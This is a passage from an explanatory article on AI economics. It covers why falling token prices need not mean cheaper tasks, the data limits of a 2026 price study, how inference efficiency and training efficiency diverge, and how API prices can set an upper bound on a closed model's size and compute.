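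The price of a finished piece of work also depends on how many tokens it uses. If the price per token falls by 40% but answers become twice as long, each answer costs 20% more. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, but the revised version withdraws it. The three revised series changed by +0.79, +0.31 and −0.48 a year in logarithms, and all three intervals include zero.

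The data were too limited for this purpose. Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model used in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The tasks series also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in a separate Epoch AI study. Zhu reports that the study estimated the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and says the task data can't test this estimate.

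### Cheap to run is not cheap to train

Even a perfect price index would measure only inference efficiency, which can change independently of training efficiency. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Producing an answer takes about 2NT operations, where T is the number of tokens the model processes and writes. Changing D while holding N and T fixed therefore changes training compute but not inference compute.

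Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens is exactly as capable as one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. The small model does about a ninth as many operations for each token it generates, but training it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for the large one. Switching from the large model to the small one would cut prices sharply but make training slightly less efficient.

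A better optimiser reduces training compute without making the finished model cheaper to run, and a reasoning model may save training compute but write much longer answers. Distillation can make a model cheap to run by relying on compute used on its teacher. Even with hardware prices removed, the index still includes gains from better serving software, which lowers the cost of each operation without reducing the number of operations.

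Training and inference efficiency are still linked through model size. If developers scale parameters and data in proportion, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, training compute grows with the square of model size. A new recipe that matches an old model's performance using a third of the parameters and a third of the data therefore needs a ninth of the training compute. If it uses the same amount of data as before, it needs a third of the compute, and if it uses three times as much data, it needs the same compute as before. A threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency is therefore compatible with a ninefold, threefold or zero yearly gain in training efficiency, even if the whole inference gain comes from smaller models.

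Prices are more useful for setting a rough upper limit on a closed model's size. At $2 an hour and the average speed of Meta's training runs, one dollar pays for about 6 × 10^17 operations on an H100. A company that charges $1 for a million tokens and covers its costs can therefore use at most 6 × 10^11 operations per token, or about 300 billion active parameters. The real limit is probably lower, because chips often run much less efficiently when generating text than in training. Unless the company is selling at a loss, this limit and a guess about the amount of training data give an upper estimate of pre-training compute.
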